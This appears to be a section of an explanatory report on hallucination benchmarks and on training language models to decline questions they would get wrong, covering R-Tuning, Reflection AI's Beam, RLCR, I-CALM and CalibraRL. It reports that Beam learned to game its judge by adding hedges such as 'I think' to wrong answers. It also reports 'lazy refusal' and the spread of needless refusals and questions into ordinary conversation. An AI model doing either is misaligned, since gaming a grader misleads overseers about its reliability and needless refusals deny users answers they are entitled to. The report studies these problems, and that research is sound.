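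*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) asked four models the same questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in seven equivalent wordings, with five attempts at each wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, rewording a question flipped the answer between right and wrong more often than repeating it did. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 8B's answers were inconsistent on 6.6% of repeats and 17.2% of rewordings. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, which got only about 1% of the questions right and so had few right answers that could change to wrong ones. All four models are small or dated by the standards of late 2026.

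The best current models have the same problem on a smaller scale, even when the questions are easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 prompts that most people can handle. In one, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, so that a model has to solve the same kind of problem more than once.

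The five best models got between 96% and 98% of the prompts right on a single attempt. They solved every family when one success in several attempts was enough, but only 85.8% of families on average when they had to succeed every time, across repeated attempts and variants. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. For the least consistent of the 18 models, the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time was 80 percentage points.

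Some of this gap is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, gets four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also chose prompts in a way that makes models look worse. They started from failures that people had shared on social media, and kept a new prompt only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts.

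The exam isn't a test of learned knowledge. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual questions than on text. The exam is relevant to factual questions only indirectly, in that one correct answer from a model is weaker evidence than it seems, even when the question is well within the model's ability.

### What short-answer tests leave out

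AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA ask for a single fact. A person who asks an assistant about a drug usually gets several paragraphs, which might state the right dose and add an invented side effect. Tests of long responses, such as HalluHard and FACTS Grounding, check claims one at a time and can catch this. A low hallucination rate on short questions doesn't guarantee a low rate in long responses, because on a short question the model decides whether to answer, not which details to include.

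Every question in AA-Omniscience is also supposed to have exactly one answer, so an abstention always reflects what the model knows. The test doesn't measure whether a model notices that a question rests on a false premise or lacks necessary information. *AbstentionBench* found that failing to notice such problems is a separate weakness.

The difficulty of the questions affects the results even more. The researchers wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and most people ask easier ones. If a model knows the answers to 95% of someone's questions and has a hallucination rate of 69% on the rest, about 3.5% of its responses will be wrong. If the rate is 11%, about 0.5% will be wrong. Both rates may be different on easier questions, though, and Jackson and colleagues caution against applying their groupings of models to question sets of a different difficulty.

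Results also vary by subject. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States and Britain. Because GPT-5 wrote and filtered the questions, their wording may suit OpenAI's models, though any such advantage was probably small, given GPT-5's net score.

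Finally, the grading contains errors. The original instructions to the grader include an example in which 1.75 meters counts as correct when the reference answer is 1.73. In another, "100.2 million" is correct for "100 million", while "28.1 million" is only partly correct for "28" because it gives more detail than necessary. Errors in the reference answers also distort the scores, and they matter more as models improve. Suppose 2% of the references were wrong and both leading models gave the true answer to those questions. Fable 5.1's share of wrong answers would be 20% instead of 22%, and Carbon's would be about 3% instead of 5%, so roughly two in five of Carbon's recorded errors would be mistakes in the test.

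## Training models to decline (2024 onward)

The leading models on AA-Omniscience differ more in how often they decline than in how often they are right. Developers can change how often a model declines without teaching it any facts, because the model usually has some information about whether its answer is right. It is harder to make the model decline specifically the questions it would get wrong.

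### Learning from its own mistakes

In *R-Tuning*, an early method, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every question in a training set once. They added "I am sure" to the reference answer if the model's answer matched it and "I am unsure" if it didn't, then fine-tuned the model on these examples. At test time, the model answers and then states whether it is sure, so the software can withhold the unsure answers.

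After training with this method, models with 3 to 13 billion parameters refused 87% to 99% of the time on three sets of questions with no proper answer, many of which involved invented concepts or false premises. Models fine-tuned in the ordinary way on all the answers refused only 1% to 35% of the time. But a model that refused every question would have scored 100%, so this test doesn't measure needless refusals.

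Later versions often replaced the answer itself with "I don't know", and these did cause needless refusals. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report that accuracy fell by more than a third on both TriviaQA (from 45.1% to 28.6%) and Natural Questions (from 24.7% to 15.9%).

Zhu and colleagues identify two conflicts in the training data. First, very similar questions can get opposite labels. If a model gets two such questions right about half the time, one may be labelled "known" and the other "unknown" after a single attempt at each, and the model can't learn a consistent rule from them. Second, the labels go out of date during training. When they briefly trained Llama 3 8B on material it already knew well, it improved on 69% of the questions it had been more likely to get wrong than right. A fixed label of "I don't know" would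 have taught it to decline some questions it could now answer.

Their remedy trains the model to say "I don't know" only to questions it answers inconsistently and mostly incorrectly, and leaves out questions on which it improves during a trial run.

### How Reflection AI trained Beam to decline

Reflection AI used such training at a much larger scale on Beam, its 501-billion-parameter model. The company first generated short questions from documents in Beam's own training text, such as which north Texas newspaperman is credited with inventing "Two-Alarm Chili" (Wick Fowler). It filtered out questions that were ambiguous, had false premises or had answers that change over time. Beam had to answer without any documents.

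Reinforcement learning can make a response more common only if the model already gives it sometimes, and Beam rarely declined to answer. Reflection AI therefore first fine-tuned it on examples that were about two thirds abstentions and one third right answers. An earlier version of Beam, which had already gone through this training, produced the examples by answering each question 16 times at six levels of reasoning effort. Reflection AI took abstentions only from questions that this version never got right, and right answers only from questions that it never got wrong. This leaves out the borderline questions behind the first of Zhu and colleagues' conflicts.

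Reflection AI then chose questions for the reinforcement learning itself, again by sampling 16 responses to each. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when Beam was more than 50% likely to be right. The training method compares responses to the same question, so a question provides no training signal if all 16 responses receive the same reward. Reflection AI discarded those questions and drew equally from five bands of average reward, from hard to easy. In the low bands, it kept only questions with at least one abstention.

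This invented example shows how the same reward for declining can encourage a model to decline in some cases and discourage it in others. The last three columns give each response's reward minus the average for that question. Training makes responses with positive values more likely.

| Question | Right, declined, wrong | Average reward | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for the model | 4, 4, 8 | 0.38 | +0.63 | +0.13 | −0.38 |
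| Easy for the model | 12, 2, 2 | 0.81 | +0.19 | −0.31 | −0.81 |

Declining scores above the sample's average exactly when the sample contains more wrong answers than right ones. Unlike a fixed label, this comparison uses fresh responses throughout training, so it can reflect changes in what the model can answer.

### Hedging to please the grader

Reflection AI had first tried a finer scale with five levels, which were, from best to worst, a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, an abstention, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This scale seems better suited to how people talk, since "I think it was Wick Fowler" is more useful than a refusal if it is right and less harmful than a flat statement if it is wrong.

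The judge, a language model, inferred confidence from the wording, and Beam learned to exploit this. Adding a phrase such as "I think" can move a wrong answer up a level, even if the model is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Reflection AI went back to three reward levels and made the judge stricter. A response that listed several answers now counted against the model, and a hedged answer counted as an abstention whether or not it was right. This removed the reward for choosing the right degree of hedging. The model still had some incentive to hedge, because a hedged wrong answer earned 0.5 instead of 0. The company accepted this partly because it wanted Beam to keep offering tentative answers in other settings, where a refusal would be less helpful.

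### What changed in Beam

As training went on, Beam made fewer confident errors on questions held back for testing, and its accuracy on questions it already knew stayed about the same. Together, these results are better evidence than a lower hallucination rate alone.

Extra reasoning also did less harm after the reinforcement learning. Of the questions that Beam declined at low reasoning effort, it answered 41% wrongly at high effort before the training and 12% after it. *AbstentionBench* had found that reasoning often leads models to answer instead of declining, and this result suggests that training can correct much of that tendency. However, the two percentages may cover different questions, because the trained model probably declined more of them at low effort.

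Reflection AI also trained another model from the same starting point, but for coding, reasoning and other agentic tasks instead. It had a net score of 0.2 on the public questions of AA-Omniscience, compared with 10.7 for the model trained to decline. Not all of this gap is due to the training to decline, which made up only about 3% of the reinforcement learning tasks, because the two models differed in many other ways. A final model that combined the two scored 11.3.

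### Rewarding an accurate percentage

Beam's reward teaches one threshold, but someone checking a drug dose needs a higher one than someone playing a quiz. A model that stated an accurate percentage would let each user choose. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with a method called RLCR. The model writes an answer and a confidence *q*, and its reward is

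1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right, and −*q*² if it is wrong.

If the answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states a confidence of *q*, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*². This is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives only 0.20. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer to which it assigns the highest probability.

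Some penalties for inaccurate confidence lack this second property. A common alternative adds to the reward the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right and the model reports 50% confidence, the expected reward is 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. The model would do better by writing an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence, which gives a reward of 0.

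Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples so that the model would often lack the facts it needed to answer. The table also shows results on six other datasets. A ranking score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Six other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking |
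|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than a point. It improved ranking less. The average probability of the answer's tokens, which needs no extra training, ranked HotpotQA answers slightly better than RLCR did, at 0.72, although its calibration error was 0.36. On the other datasets, RLCR did better than the alternatives, but its confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of 21 points, which is too much for a user to rely on the percentage.

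### Announcing payoffs in the prompt

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can change its instructions. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tell the model that a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" scores 0.4, so answering is worthwhile only above 70% confidence. They also ask the model for its confidence and add five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence.

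They then made the model guess the answer to every question it had declined, to find out which refusals were needless. The last column below shows how many questions, out of those the model could get right, it had originally answered. The questions come from PopQA, which includes many about obscure subjects.

| Model | Instructions | Answered | Wrong among answered | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
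| GPT-5 mini | None | 97% | 53% | 99% |
| | Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 47% |
| | I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | None | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| | Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 70% | 33% | 84% |
| | I-CALM | 71% | 32% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96% | 68% | 100% |
| | Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 0.2% | 12% | 1% |
| | I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 81% |

The simple instruction affected the three models very differently. It made Llama decline almost everything, and GPT-5 mini lost more than half of its right answers. The effects of I-CALM were more even, and each model kept at least four fifths of its right answers.

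But the models were not really applying the payoffs. If they had answered only when they were at least 70% likely to be right, no more than about 30% of their answers would have been wrong, but all three had higher error rates. In a version without the principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 left GPT-5 mini's error rate at about 42%. Raising the reward for declining from 0.4 to 40 lowered it to 29%. At that reward, a model that followed the payoffs would always decline, since a right answer earned only 1 point.

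A simpler method did nearly as well as I-CALM, or better, in some cases. Zong and colleagues also ranked GPT-5 mini's answers by the model's stated confidence and kept the same number as I-CALM had. Only 32% of these were wrong. I-CALM beat this method on the other two models, most clearly on Llama.

### Checking an answer after the model writes it

A separate model can decide whether to give an answer or decline. Terven and colleagues trained their selector to predict, from the question and answer alone, whether the answer would be marked right. Its training examples came from Qwen3-14B, which answered 2,000 trivia questions four times each. On TriviaQA, the selector accepted more answers than a filter based on the original model's confidence, with a lower error rate.

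Most of the extra answers came at the stricter of two thresholds, which required the system to be more than 85% confident. At that threshold, the filter released answers to only 2 of 2,000 questions, while the selector released answers to about 21% of them, with 11% wrong.

They also trained the answering model directly by reinforcement learning, in four variants with three runs each. Before this training, the model answered 79% of the questions when told the threshold, and 43% of its answers were wrong. The trained versions answered between 28% and 46% of the questions, and 22% to 31% of those answers were wrong. None of the differences between the variants was consistent across runs, including the one meant to show whether the model benefits from a penalty that matches the threshold it has to follow.

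Part of the reason may be that training depends on differences in reward between the eight responses sampled for each question. With a threshold *t*, a right answer earned 1 − *t* and a wrong one −*t*. If all eight responses are answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, so the differences don't change. The penalty affects training only when at least one response declines. Reflection AI made sure some did by seeding abstentions and selecting questions with mixed results, whereas Terven and colleagues started from a model with no such preparation.

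The selector had four times as many training questions as each reinforcement learning run, so the results don't show that selection is better than reinforcement learning in general. The selector also learned from imperfect exact-match labels. In a sample of 62 answers graded as errors, a reviewer working with ChatGPT judged 40 to be correct. The sample was not representative, but it suggests that a selector trained this way learns to reject some correct answers.

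### Declining when the documents are not enough

A model with retrieved documents must also choose whether to answer or decline, since the search may have returned nothing useful. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models five Wikipedia passages for each question and adjusted the rewards in two ways, one of which penalizes a wrong answer more if the model gave its words a high probability. The reward for a wrong answer is −1.41 at an average token probability of 90% and −1.05 at 30%.

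Second, the reward for declining depends on whether the model's other attempts at the same question were right. It rises from −0.5 to 0.5 with the estimated chance that the model gets the question right less than half the time. Declining earns about 0.39 if one other attempt was right and four were wrong, and loses about 0.39 if four were right and one was wrong. This directly penalizes needless refusals and requires no separate labels for what the model knows.

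The next table compares several training methods for Llama 3 8B by averaging their published scores on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. TruthRL is an earlier method with fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1, which set the same 50% threshold as Beam's.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 31% | 16% | 53% |
| TruthRL | 42% | 20% | 37% |
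| CalibraRL | 36% | 14% | 50% |

CalibraRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than R-Tuning. Compared with TruthRL, it gave 6 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also 6 fewer right ones, so with this model it declined more often but was not clearly better at choosing which questions to decline. The advantage was clearer with Qwen2.5-7B, where wrong answers fell from 23% to 19% and right ones rose from 38% to 40%. Across both models, average calibration error fell by 30.8%.

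The first row shows that all three methods reduce the number of correct answers. A model trained only to be right answered 54% of the questions correctly, compared with 36% for CalibraRL. By declining half the questions, CalibraRL made 32 fewer errors per 100 questions but also gave 18 fewer correct answers.

### Caution that spreads or fails to transfer

Declining also takes less work than answering, especially for a system that has to run several searches first, so a model can learn to decline questions it could answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "lazy refusal". Its training method gives a smaller reward for declining when the model seems able to answer the question, and reduces that reward further if the model declines too often overall.

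Behavior learned on one kind of task can also spread to others. Reflection AI trained Beam to ask customers for missing details in simulated service tasks, and the model began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation. The company had to add graders that penalized these questions and unwarranted refusals.

A model may learn to decline sensibly only on the kind of question it trained on. Llama 3 8B had a net score of 5.1 on HotpotQA after CalibraRL training on that dataset, but −1.4 after training on TriviaQA, a worse score than it would get by never answering. The selector trained on trivia had the same problem on Natural Questions. Further fine-tuning can also weaken a model's ability to abstain, according to research cited in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026). Developers therefore have to test the model again on other subjects and after every later round of training.

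None of these methods gives a model facts it lacks. Reflection AI reports that its training led to fewer wrong answers rather than more right ones. A model's net score can't exceed its accuracy, even if it declines only the questions it would have got wrong. If it knows the answers to 40 questions out of 100, it can score at most 40, and only more knowledge or access to documents can raise that limit.
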